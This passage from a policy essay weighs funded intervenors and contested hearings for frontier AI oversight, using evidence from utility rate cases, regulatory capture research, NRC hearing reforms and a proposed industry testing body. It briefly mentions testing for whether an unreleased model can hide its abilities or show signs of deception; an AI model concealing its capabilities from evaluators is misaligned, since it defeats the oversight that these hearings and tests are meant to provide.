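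But discovery generally has to be relevant to the claims in the lawsuit. The states probably couldn't use a case about children and consumer protection to get OpenAI's full results on biological weapons, or its evidence about whether an unreleased model can hide its abilities. OpenAI could also withhold confidential advice from its lawyers. A protective order would probably cover much of what it did produce, and a settlement could leave that order in place.

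These lawsuits also come too late to test a developer's safety case before a release, as a hearing is supposed to do. They are about harm that people say has already happened, and they may take years. They also don't give an outside safety group any right to ask questions. A group that later intervened in a hearing could still use whatever the lawsuits had made public. For example, it could cite a staff warning when requesting the test results behind it.

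## Do hearings with intervenors prevent regulatory capture?

Intervenors probably make regulatory capture harder, but they do not prevent it. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. When intervenors are funded, the company is no longer the only party at the hearing with lawyers and data. But companies also influence regulators outside hearings, through legislators, job offers and private negotiations. After decades of contested hearings, American utilities still seem to earn higher returns than investors require.

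### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They tend to succeed because a few companies gain a lot while each member of the public loses very little. For example, the cut in returns that Fremeth and colleagues credit to consumer advocates costs an average utility millions of dollars a year but saves a household just a few dollars, so only the utility will hire lawyers to fight for the money.

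Funding an intervenor addresses this problem by paying someone to act for all the households. But it works only inside the hearing, and the company can still lobby the legislature that writes the commission's rules or the governor who appoints its members. The imbalance could be even greater for AI, because a delayed release might cost a developer a lot of money, while a tiny yearly chance of catastrophe gives each person little reason to spend time on the case.

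In 1991 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of capture through control of information. In their model, a regulator learns something the legislature cannot see, such as that a company's costs are low, and the company rewards it for keeping quiet. Intervenors are most useful against this kind of capture. If they have discovery rights, they can find the same fact and put it on the record, so the company gains much less from the regulator's silence. Without discovery, they would depend on what the regulator's staff chose to reveal.

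A commissioner who hopes to work for a utility also has a reason not to offend it. An intervenor cannot remove that incentive, but it can make favoritism harder to hide, because the commissioner has to justify the decision from the evidence. This requirement is a weak check on decisions that leave a lot to judgment, such as setting the return on equity.

Finally, regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or move in the same circles. The law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. An opponent who keeps presenting another view may help, provided the regulator takes that opponent seriously. In AI, the regulator's staff, the developer's witnesses and the intervenor's experts might all come from the same small field, so they might not question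 the assumptions they share.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against calling every bad decision capture. They want evidence that the regulator moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended this and helped cause it. A regulator can be too generous without being captured, because it is cautious, short of staff or bad at finance.

### Utility profits after decades of intervention

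If intervenors kept regulators on the public's side, allowed returns should stay fairly close to what investors require. Nobody can observe that required return directly. Regulators often estimate it with the capital asset pricing model:

required return = risk-free interest rate + beta × market risk premium

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. If the risk-free rate is 4%, a utility has to offer investors 7% with a beta of 0.6 and a market premium of 5%, but 10.3% with a beta of 0.9 and a premium of 7%. S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) puts the average allowed return for electric utilities in the first half of 2026 at 9.84%, which is far too generous under the first set of assumptions and slightly too low under the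 second.

*Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) examined 1,596 American electric rate cases decided between 1980 and 2018. It compared each allowed return with the yield on ten-year government bonds, which investors treat as nearly risk-free. The gap averaged 2.77 percentage points in 1980 and 6.68 in 2018.

Rising risk did not appear to explain the growing gap. Utilities had less debt relative to shareholders' money than in the early 1980s, their underlying business had become less risky by the usual measure, and the premium for holding shares in general had fallen. Each of these changes should have narrowed the gap.

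*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) estimates how much utilities were overpaid, using more than 3,500 electricity and gas cases from 1980 to 2022. Under its central assumptions, allowed returns have mostly been 2 to 5 percentage points above the required return in recent decades. Under the assumptions most favorable to utilities, the excess was 0.5 to 2 points. The estimated cost to customers is about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Electricity customers bear most of this cost, and their share equals roughly 3% of what these companies charged for electricity in 2019.

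High returns also give a utility a reason to build more than it needs, because it earns the return on whatever it builds. *Rate of return regulation revisited* (2026), the later version of the study, finds that one extra percentage point of return is associated with 2% to 4% more capital. Most of the $7 billion comes from the high returns, not from this extra building.

Timing seems to be part of the explanation, because utilities usually decide when to file a rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns rise quickly after interest rates go up and fall slowly after they come down. Each extra year between cases was associated with a gap about 0.14 points wider. Utilities apparently wait when the old return suits them, and an intervenor cannot cross-examine anyone if no case is filed. This makes it more plausible that rate reviews dropped in states with consumer advocates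 because some utilities avoided them to keep a generous return.

### Is it capture?

Rode and Fischbeck doubt that capture explains the growing gap. They point out that outside parties intervene in most rate cases, and that the proportion of utilities' requested return that regulators granted stayed about the same over the 38 years.

Neither reason is very strong. The presence of intervenors does not show that they succeed. A steady proportion is also consistent with gradual failure. If utilities lower their requests more slowly than their costs fall, a regulator that always cuts requests by the same share will let the gap grow. The proportion also may not describe recent rate increases as a whole. Regulators approved 64% of the dollars that utilities requested over the past five years, up from an average of 52% over the previous two decades, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory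 figures reported by the trade publication Utility Dive.

Rode and Fischbeck suggest that regulators and investors became attached to a round number. Allowed returns fell toward 10% and bunched there between 2010 and 2015, even though interest rates were very low. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that regulators choose whole numbers surprisingly often. This looks more like a shared habit than a corrupt deal, but it still benefited the utilities, and intervenors did not break it for years.

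Utilities reply that they have to compete for investors' money. Robert Leming, an executive at Pepco Holdings, told Utility Dive that a utility allowed a lower return than similar companies may struggle to raise capital. Credit agencies downgraded several Connecticut utilities, citing an inconsistent and unsupportive regulatory environment, and customers can end up paying the higher borrowing costs that result. The industry's trade group also describes state regulators as independent and their proceedings as open.

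A July 2026 paper from Aii argues that returns have trended downward for two decades and do not seem to be pushing up bills. Returns did fall, but this does not answer the complaint, because interest rates fell faster for most of that time. A better objection is that interest rates have risen a lot since 2021, after most of the cases in both studies, so the gap between returns and interest rates is probably narrower now. Rode and Fischbeck also cite European research in which courts found that regulators who followed the standard formula had set returns too low.

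Some overpayment is still likely, since allowed returns exceeded even the estimate most favorable to the utilities. Neither study has enough evidence to show that utilities caused it by capturing their regulators.

### California's 0.3-point cut

A recent California case had many intervenors and plenty of evidence. Four large utilities asked the California Public Utilities Commission for returns of 11% to 11.75%. Opponents included the state's public advocate, the Sierra Club, large industrial customers, small businesses, and local agencies that buy power for residents in place of the utility. The Environmental Defense Fund filed Rode and Fischbeck's paper as an exhibit.

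In the CPUC's revised proposed decision, the parties' estimates using the capital asset pricing model ranged from about 5.4% (the Sierra Club and a partner) to more than 11% (the utilities). No party accepted another's results. Southern California Edison's expert read testimony from six of the intervenors' witnesses and still considered 11.75% reasonable. The commission wrote that it would not "litigate the specific mechanics" of the models.

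The commission first proposed cutting each utility's return on equity by 0.35 percentage points, but reduced the cut to 0.3 after the utilities objected, according to E&E News' *California regulators propose softening cuts to utilities' return on equity*. The commissioners approved the smaller cut 4–1 in December 2025. The table uses figures from the Sierra Club.

| Utility | 2025 return | Utility's request | Sierra Club's figure | Midpoint of the two | Approved for 2026 |
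|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas & Electric | 10.28% | 11.3% | 6.22% | 8.76% | 9.98% |
| Southern California Edison | 10.33% | 11.75% | 6.11% | 8.93% | 10.03% |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 10.23% | 11.25% | 6.15% | 8.70% | 9.93% |
| Southern California Gas | 10.08% | 11% | 6.21% | 8.61% | 9.78% |

Every approved return was more than a point above the midpoint, although the Sierra Club complained that the commission had "split the difference". Each was exactly 0.3 points below the old one, so the commission probably started from the existing returns and adjusted them slightly. It could defend the result because, using another common model, most intervenors calculated figures in the 9% range and the utilities calculated figures in the 10% range. The new returns were also the lowest since 2006.

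Commissioner Darcie Houck, who voted no, said the cut would lower the four companies' total return by almost $100 million in the first year, as Utility Dive reported. But the total would still rise by $840 million from 2025 because the commission had recently approved so much new investment. Intervenors' gains in one proceeding can therefore be outweighed by their losses in another.

An AI regulator given two very different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe might likewise examine neither of the models behind them and approve whatever resembled its last decision. A duty to answer intervenors' testimony would therefore have to cover such technical disagreements.

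### Would returns be higher without intervenors?

Utilities' returns can be high and still be lower than they would be without intervenors. Fremeth and colleagues estimated that having a public advocate in the state lowers returns by 0.45 points. If that is right, and if Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central range of 2 to 5 points is the excess that remains, advocates remove between a twelfth and a fifth of what the excess would otherwise be. Under the assumptions most favorable to utilities, they remove between a fifth and a half. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and companies, but it suggests that advocates reduce excess returns without coming close to eliminating them.

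Less confrontational systems may do better. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis calculate that Britain has allowed its energy networks returns up to 4 percentage points lower than American ones, even though British consumer bodies have weaker rights to an answer from the regulator. They caution that the two countries' utilities and investors differ in many ways. Rode and Fischbeck note that Canadian regulators, who use a formula more often, also tended to set lower returns than American ones. They suggest that a formula fixed in advance could replace adversarial hearings on returns, or at least provide a default that regulators would have to justify departing from.

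Formulas for setting returns have disappointed too. California used one, and regulatory staff there thought it had kept returns too high after the 2008 financial crisis. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend giving regulators more financial expertise, setting a fixed schedule for cases, and having the regulator publish its own estimate before the company does. In a brief for the American Economic Liberties Project, Ellis, a former Sempra strategist who now argues for lower utility profits, also recommends that consumer advocates coordinate better.

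This evidence favors an AI regulator that can judge a safety case itself even if no intervenor takes part. The way utilities time their rate cases also strengthens the argument for holding AI hearings on fixed dates.

### How companies can capture the hearing itself

Intervenors can also be influenced, and a private settlement is an obvious opportunity to do so. In Rode and Fischbeck's data, the gap between the allowed return and the bond yield averaged 6.29 percentage points in settled cases and 4.64 in fully litigated ones. However, these averages mix cases from different decades, and after adjusting for other factors, Rode and Fischbeck estimate an effect of only about 0.08 points. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared cases decided in the same month and found that returns were about 0.3 points lower when the parties litigated to the end. This is only a correlation, since tough commissions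 may attract more litigation, or parties may settle when the company has a strong case. But an intervenor can also agree to stop opposing a return that every customer pays in exchange for a concession to its own members.

A utility, its regulator and the main customer groups may also face each other every year or two, and an intervenor that expects to need the company's cooperation next time might drop its most hostile questions. The AI field is even smaller. The four groups that signed agreements in November to assess OpenAI are among the best-qualified outsiders to question its safety claims. If one of them also served as a funded intervenor, it could lose its access to the company for questioning those claims rigorously. An AI regulator should probably keep evaluators and intervenors separate, or guarantee evaluators' access by law.

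Intervenors also bring their own interests. California's industrial customers and households both wanted utilities to earn lower returns, so the industrial customers' experts helped households too. The two groups would disagree about how to divide the remaining costs, because a lower bill for factories can mean a higher one for homes. In an AI case, a rival developer might likewise critique a safety test very well and then argue for a standard that only it could meet.

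A company may not need to influence the intervenors if it can persuade politicians to cut their funding. Ivey lists three states that closed their public advocates' offices, though it does not show that utilities caused the closures. An advocate whose budget politicians vote on each year has some reason to avoid annoying them.

Electing regulators is not a reliable remedy for capture. Fremeth and colleagues found much lower returns under elected commissioners, but Rode and Fischbeck found no significant effect overall, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found some evidence of higher returns.

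### Who shapes AI policy

AI companies exert much of their influence before there is any decision for a hearing to examine. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are experts' impressions, not measurements of how much influence companies have. Discovery would help with the control of information but would do little about agenda-setting, which helps determine whether a hearing takes place and which risks it covers.

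People also move between policy groups, governments and developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, had 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it came out in November, writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, adviser Dean Ball had joined OpenAI, and writer Michael Chen had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries under SB 53.

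The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they changed its advice. Developers and governments both need people who understand the subject, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with industry connections might know too little to do its job. People who leave the companies can also become well-informed critics, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. But someone who wrote the rules for a state may later help a company satisfy them, and an expert who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to testify against one. Funding could help by letting experts earn a living as witnesses for intervenors.

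### The proposed industry standards body

The largest current proposal would give the companies a formal role in oversight. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body to test frontier models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

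Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a testing body with federal oversight and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of its funding. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangers such as cyberattack skills, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

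Leaders of other developers wanted something broadly similar. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored an agency like the one that regulates aviation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI an international forum like the one for nuclear energy. Hassabis told Axios in a separate interview that he hoped to have the body he proposed running by the end of the year. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body by mid-September.

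There is a good case for letting the industry lead. The companies know the most about their models, as the Carnegie report accepts, and they can pay for scarce experts and the computing power that large tests require. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter, which few government agencies could do through ordinary rulemaking. Voluntary testing could also begin without waiting for Congress. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that shared industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). This is a serious concern because a developer that tests carefully on its own may lose customers to one that does not.

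But the proposal would also create most of the conditions for capture. The companies would provide most of the money and be consulted on the first tests, and many of the staff would probably come from them or hope to join them. Established developers might also favor standards that burden newcomers, as Stigler's theory would predict. Hassabis answers some of these concerns. He wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests and would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities. But his essay gives no outside group a right to see the evidence or challenge a passing grade.

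In a letter to the Senate on September 16, published by ARI (2026), 20 organizations and five individuals asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and no federal override of stronger state laws. The signatories included groups from well outside the AI safety field, such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies.

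Government standards would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but utility commissions are also government bodies, and they still seem to have allowed excessive returns. The coalition did not ask for hearings or a right to question developers, although several of its members would be natural intervenors. Without that right, they would have to trust the government's interpretation of evidence they could not see.

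The two approaches could work together. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting a similar offer that AI companies made to the G7 governments, if government and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. An industry body could run the tests quickly while a public agency set the pass mark and heard challenges from intervenors. The agency would need access to the raw results and the power to order new tests. Otherwise intervenors would be cross-examining the developer about a test that its own industry had designed, and no one at the hearing could run a different one.

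## How much time and money do contested hearings take?

Contested hearings usually take between seven months and a little over two years, and the lawyers, experts and officials involved can cost several million dollars. This cost is small compared with the value of a reactor or a frontier model. A delay can cost the applicant far more than the hearing, so whether a hearing is affordable depends mostly on how long it delays the decision.

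### What a rate case costs

A large utility can spend millions of dollars on lawyers and consultants for one rate case. Commissions generally treat reasonable hearing costs as a normal business expense, which the company collects from its customers over the next few years. For example, a utility with two million customers that spends $3 million and recovers it over three years charges each customer 50 cents a year. Customers hardly notice, and the company has little reason to economize, especially if it is asking for an extra $100 million a year.

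Missouri's commission tried to change this incentive in a 2015 case. It let Kansas City Power & Light recover most of its hearing costs only in proportion to the share of its request that was granted, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 2016. Under such a rule, a company that requests $100 million and gets $60 million can pass 60% of these costs on to customers, and its shareholders pay the rest. This gives the company a reason to spend less on the hearing and to request less.

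Deadlines keep most rate cases fairly short. Vermont's commission has seven months to decide, and Illinois's has 11. The Consumers Energy case in Michigan took almost ten months. The State Farm insurance case in California lasted about 21 months and still ended without a full hearing.

### What each side spends on a nuclear hearing

Nuclear licensing has a better breakdown of costs by party. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposed rule published on March 3, estimates how many hours each side spends when someone requests a hearing. The table multiplies those hours by the NRC's hourly rates.

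| Who does the work | Hours now | Cost per hour now | Cost now | Cost under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3,925 | $459 | $1.80 million | $1.51 million |
| NRC judges and their advisers | 4,700 | $158 | $0.74 million | $0.55 million |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | $158 | $0.66 million | $0.48 million |
| Opponents | 1,950 | $296 | $0.58 million | $0.54 million |
| Total | 14,725 | | $3.78 million | $3.08 million |

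A full hearing must cost more than this, because the averages include proceedings that end early. The NRC expects only a third of hearing requests to lead to an evidentiary hearing. It had little internal data on its judges' time and calls its estimate of that time very uncertain. The $158 hourly rate leaves out overhead. If the true rate were twice as high, the government's share would rise from $1.4 million to $2.8 million.

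Even so, these sums are small compared with the cost of a delay. Cohen estimated that each extra month of licensing raised a reactor's real cost by a little under 1%. For a $10 billion reactor, that is almost $100 million a month, or about 25 times what all the parties together spend on an average proceeding.

### The NRC's new deadlines

According to the NRC's slides for a public meeting in March, also titled *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a contested case can take up to 27 months from the first public notice to a decision if the staff's review of the application takes 18 months. Deciding whether to admit any contentions typically takes five and a half months, and the evidentiary hearing takes at least nine. Most of the remaining year is spent waiting for the staff to finish its review.

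The proposal would have cut the total to eight or nine months, mainly by starting the hearing as soon as practicable after the judges admitted a contention. For one-year reviews, the total would have fallen from as much as 20 months to seven. It would also have set strict deadlines for judges, who could extend them only in "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". The NRC's example is a board that allowed more time after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because security information was unavailable. The schedule allowed a second hearing on problems that came up later, but after a certain date a new objection would have had to raise a significant issue likely to change the outcome.

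The NRC expected these changes to save $51.7 million over five years, or about $690,000 for each of 75 proceedings. Before subtracting the small cost of writing the rule, the government would have saved $27.8 million, applicants $21.5 million and opponents $2.7 million. Opponents would have saved the least partly because the proposal required groups to use lawyers. Opponents' hours would have fallen by 15%, but their costs by only 6%.

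The NRC adopted a final version on October 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). It took effect on December 3 and applies to hearings announced from that date. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an article for investors, describes three tracks:

| Track | Typical application | Days from notice to target completion |
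|---|---|---|
| Standard | A reactor without an already approved design | 262 |
| Focused | Most license renewals | 217 |
| Expedited | Certain small increases in a plant's power | 147 to 162 |

The NRC now estimates that the rule will save all parties a combined $67.4 million between 2026 and 2030, including $33.1 million for applicants. But the agency has not yet completed a hearing under the rule, and the old schedule also allowed about nine months for the evidentiary stage, which took substantially longer on average. The new deadlines are firmer, though, because judges can extend them only in "extraordinary circumstances".

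### What opponents may lose

Supporters of the change think the old hearings spent too much effort on minor matters. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), calls the process "formalistic, lengthy and costly" and argues that many of the problems had little to do with safety or the environment. In Cohen's study of reactors from the 1960s and 1970s, however, the longest delays came with objections about accidents, and arguments over procedure had no measurable effect. The NRC has simplified its hearings a lot since then, so her results may not apply to recent cases.

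The NRC received 33 comments on its proposal and then dropped several provisions that would have made it harder to oppose a license. One would have barred non-lawyers from representing groups. The NRC had complained that they often misunderstood its procedures and filed documents the rules did not allow. That is probably true, and the group that lost its evidence in the Duke Power case might have done better with a lawyer. But barring non-lawyers would not have given poor groups the money to hire a lawyer.

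The NRC also dropped a plan to make opponents submit more of their evidence at the start and added 10 to 20 days to several of the judges' deadlines. According to Gayed, the final rule does not change who may request a hearing or make it harder to get a contention admitted.

Opponents will still have less time and fewer documents. The deadline to request a hearing used to be 60 days, and is now 45 on the Focused track and 30 on the Expedited one. A well-funded group with experts already on contract can probably meet these deadlines, but a new group may spend all 30 days looking for an engineer. The staff no longer has to hand over a file of documents for the hearing, and companies and other parties generally don't have to disclose internal text and voice messages.

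Some of these cuts would be risky to copy for AI. A developer's staff may discuss doubts about a safety test in chat messages but leave them out of formal reports. In the emergency cooling hearings, the opponents received internal memos and early drafts. Starting early also has a drawback, because the opponents may have to attack a safety case that the developer is still changing, as happened at Sizewell B. The NRC's rule partly allows for this by letting a hearing wait if the staff can't yet take a position.

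### Hearings that nobody has to request

The NRC has also changed its "mandatory" hearings, which federal law requires for a new reactor even if nobody objects. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces them to 1957, when the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In recent decades, the commissioners generally held these hearings near the end of a review, without public participation, to check the staff's work.

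In 2026 the NRC turned the mandatory hearing into a public meeting, held about 30 days after it accepts an application. The staff and the applicant can give presentations, and members of the public can speak for up to five minutes each, for a total of up to three hours. People can send written comments for two more weeks. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a companion rule that took effect on May 15, removed regulations that hindered this change.

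The public gains a chance to speak at a meeting, but the NRC no longer formally confirms its staff's work at the end of the review. TMIA, a nuclear watchdog group named after Three Mile Island, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the meeting comes before the safety review exists and produces no findings or binding outcome. The NRC replies that it now has no role in promoting nuclear power, that its reviews are more open than they were, and that formal confirmation is no longer necessary. Contested hearings remain available, but only if an opponent submits an admissible contention. Bills in both houses of Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing altogether.

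Without a final check of this kind, an AI regulator would depend on an intervenor turning up for every model.

### Why both sides keep spending

The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a raffle. Two sides buy tickets, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. Suppose the prize is $100 and each side has bought 25 tickets for $1 each. A 26th ticket would raise the buyer's chance from 50% to just under 51%, an increase worth about 98 cents. That is less than the ticket's price, so both sides stop there. They have spent $50 between them, and their chances are the same as if each had bought a single ticket.

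In general, a side that spends *x* against an opponent who spends *y* for a prize *V* can expect to gain:

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each side should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when *V* × *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1, where *V* is the value of winning, *x* is the side's own spending and *y* is its opponent's. If the sides are equal, *x* = *y* and each spends *V*/4.

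If the prize were the launch of an AI model worth *V* = $2 billion, each side would spend $500 million. No intervenor would spend that much, because it doesn't stand to gain $2 billion, so it is more realistic to assume that the intervenor has a fixed budget *B*. The developer's best response is to spend √(*VB*) − *B*. If the intervenor had $1 million, the developer would spend about $44 million and win 98% of the time. If the intervenor had $5 million, the developer would spend $95 million and win 95% of the time. Funding an intervenor can therefore lead the developer to spend many times the amount of the grant.

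Actual nuclear hearings are much cheaper than this. The NRC's averages of $1.8 million for the applicant and $0.58 million for opponents would fit the formula if a license were worth about $10 million, but a new reactor is worth billions. Applicants may spend so little because the rules and the evidence give opponents little chance of stopping a plant. Extra spending also helps less and less once a company has found its best evidence and hired good witnesses. The raffle also leaves out the facts of the case, and the strength of an argument should matter more to a judge than the money spent on it.

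The model is more useful for showing what makes spending grow. Both sides will spend less if the result depends less on how much each spends. If the result were only a fifth as sensitive to relative spending, equal opponents in the $2 billion contest would each spend $100 million instead of $500 million. Page limits, fixed deadlines and a regulator with its own experts could all make extra spending less effective.

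A regulator can also lower the stakes by letting a developer that loses repair its safety case and return. Suppose the developer would earn the $2 billion evenly over two years and could return in three months. Losing would then cost it about $250 million instead of the full $2 billion, and two equal sides would each spend about $63 million. They would spend much more if a refusal were final.

### The peanut butter hearing

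The Food and Drug Administration's peanut butter rule is the classic American example of excessive formal procedure. In 1959 the agency proposed a minimum peanut content for peanut butter, and the main dispute eventually narrowed to whether it should be 90%, as the agency wanted, or 87%, as manufacturers preferred.

The law at the time gave objectors a right to a trial-like hearing with cross-examination. The agency held one in 1965 and 1966, and the transcript was more than 7,700 pages long. Ruth Desmond, who led the consumer group Federation of Homemakers, took part and supported a higher peanut content. The agency set the minimum at 90% peanuts in 1968, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1970, 11 years after the first proposal. In 1990 Congress removed the right to such hearings for most food standards.

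The difference between 87% and 90% was worth little to any one shopper, but it affected the cost of every jar a manufacturer sold. Manufacturers could also keep using their existing recipes until the rule took effect, so a slow hearing did them no harm. But an AI developer that needed approval before a release would want a quick decision, and an opponent that wanted to stop the model could gain from dragging out the case. If the hearing took place after release, the developer would be in the same position as the peanut butter makers. The regulator should therefore expect delaying tactics from whichever side prefers things as they are, and set a deadline that neither side can extend by itself.

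### Keeping up with new models

Even the NRC's new schedule is slow by the standards of AI. Anthropic published its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, which was 147 days later. The shortest target on the NRC's fastest track, which is for simple changes to existing plants, is also 147 days.

A Standard hearing that began with a notice on April 7 would finish on December 25. A 27-month case under the old procedure would last until July 2028. By then the hearing would probably be about a model that few customers still used.

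Even if parts of the ruling applied to newer models, it would come too late to prevent harm from the model under review. A hearing before release would have to be much shorter than a nuclear one, or overlap with the developer's own testing. The NRC's figures support overlap, since the largest single time saving comes from ending the wait between admitting a contention and starting the hearing.

### What a delay costs, and what it might prevent

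Suppose a hearing delays a model by four months, each month of delay costs the developer $100 million in lost profit, and the lawyers, experts and officials cost another $10 million. The total is $410 million, of which $400 million comes from the delay. If the hearing runs alongside the developer's tests and adds only two weeks, the total falls to $60 million.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, close to the values that American agencies use, the loss would be $100 billion. If the hearing would prevent one in five such catastrophes by exposing a weakness that the developer then fixes, its expected benefit is $20 billion times the chance of the catastrophe.

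| Chance of catastrophe without a hearing | Expected harm avoided | Net result with a four-month delay | Net result with a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $2,000 | −$410 million | −$60 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | −$408 million | −$58 million |
| 1 in 100 | $200 million | −$210 million | +$140 million |
| 1 in 20 | $1 billion | +$590 million | +$940 million |

If the hearing causes a four-month delay, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above about 2%. For a two-week delay, the threshold is 0.3%. Both thresholds are lower for a worse catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, they fall to about 0.02% for a four-month delay and about 0.003% for a two-week delay.

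The example leaves out several things that could matter. Some of the developer's lost profit would go to its competitors, so that part isn't a loss to society. Customers would also miss the new model's benefits during the delay. A hearing will sometimes reject a safe model because the developer argued for it badly, which adds more delay. The benefit of a hearing also shrinks if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model without one.

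But the chance of catastrophe matters most, because plausible estimates of it differ by far more than estimates of the developer's losses. Doubling the monthly loss only doubles the cost of delay, whereas the expected harm in the table varies by a factor of 500,000. A developer that puts the risk at one in ten million will conclude that any hearing is a waste of money, and it will be right if its estimate is correct.

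The regulator can't accept that estimate, since the hearing is supposed to test it. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 95% chance that the developer is right and a 5% chance that its safety case is badly wrong, in which case the risk of catastrophe is one in ten. The overall risk is about 0.5%, and the hearing would avoid an expected $100 million of harm. This would justify a two-week delay but not a four-month one. This regulator's decision depends much more on how often safety cases are badly wrong than on legal fees.

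## Who should be funded, by whom and on what test?

An AI regulator should probably pay intervenors while they work, with money raised by a levy on developers and awarded by a board that neither the developers nor the regulator controls. Michigan's utility program comes closest to this. Many other programs make groups wait for their money, or let the regulator decide whether its own critics deserve it. In the 1970s, the federal government paid members of the public to take part in some of its proceedings, but the attempt ended in a political fight over who got the money.

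### How the money moves

Thirteen states have active programs for paying intervenors, according to Westbrook and colleagues. In most of them, utilities provide the money and pass the cost on to customers. The table compares five of these states with a standing public advocate.

| Program | Who decides | When a group gets the money | What the group must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The commission | After the case | Financial hardship and a substantial contribution |
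| Michigan | An independent board | Up to 85% as costs arise, the rest after a final report | A grant application beforehand and an acceptable report |
| Wisconsin | The commission | After it files its expenses, within an approved amount | Hardship, and an interest that a fair decision must consider |
| Minnesota | The commission | After the case, up to $75,000 | Six things, including that the commission adopted part of its position |
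| Illinois, 2021 law | The commission, with an outside administrator's advice | After the case | That the commission adopted a material recommendation |
| Illinois, since June 2026 | The same | After the case, with some interim payments | Participation that the commission does not find immaterial |
| Standing public advocate | Usually the legislature, through the office's budget | Every year | Nothing case by case |

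In California, a group must announce early that it intends to claim payment, take part in the case, and then submit time sheets showing who worked on which issue. It must also prove hardship, which is usually easy for membership groups because each member has little at stake compared with the cost of the case. The utility pays whatever the commission approves, with no upper limit. In 2021, FTI Consulting put the total at $10 million to $15 million a year.

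The governor appoints the five members of Michigan's board. Members may not have recently worked for a utility or had financial ties to one, and they may not belong to a group that applies for money. The fund provides about $2.1 million a year for grants and another $1.9 million for the attorney general's work on behalf of customers, so the same levy supports both a public advocate and private groups.

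Wisconsin's commission decides the cases and chooses whom to pay. Between 2016 and January 2019, groups asked for about $1.76 million and received $1.4 million, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Intervenor Compensation* (2019). The Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin received 93% of that money. Advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that the commission's view of whether environmental groups represent the public interest had changed with the commissioners' politics.

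### Should a group have to win?

Under Illinois's 2021 law, a group got no funding unless the commission adopted one of its material recommendations on a significant issue. This gave groups a reason to stick to arguments the commission already liked. The rule was also hard to apply to settlements, and commissioners ruling on an issue might also be deciding whether their critics got paid. Few groups applied. At the end of 2025 the fund held more than $6 million, and the seven requests granted that year totaled about $469,000.

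The 2026 amendment drops the requirement to win but keeps a useful feature of the old law. An outside administrator recommends an award, generally within 30 days, and the recommendation takes effect automatically if the commission misses its own deadline.

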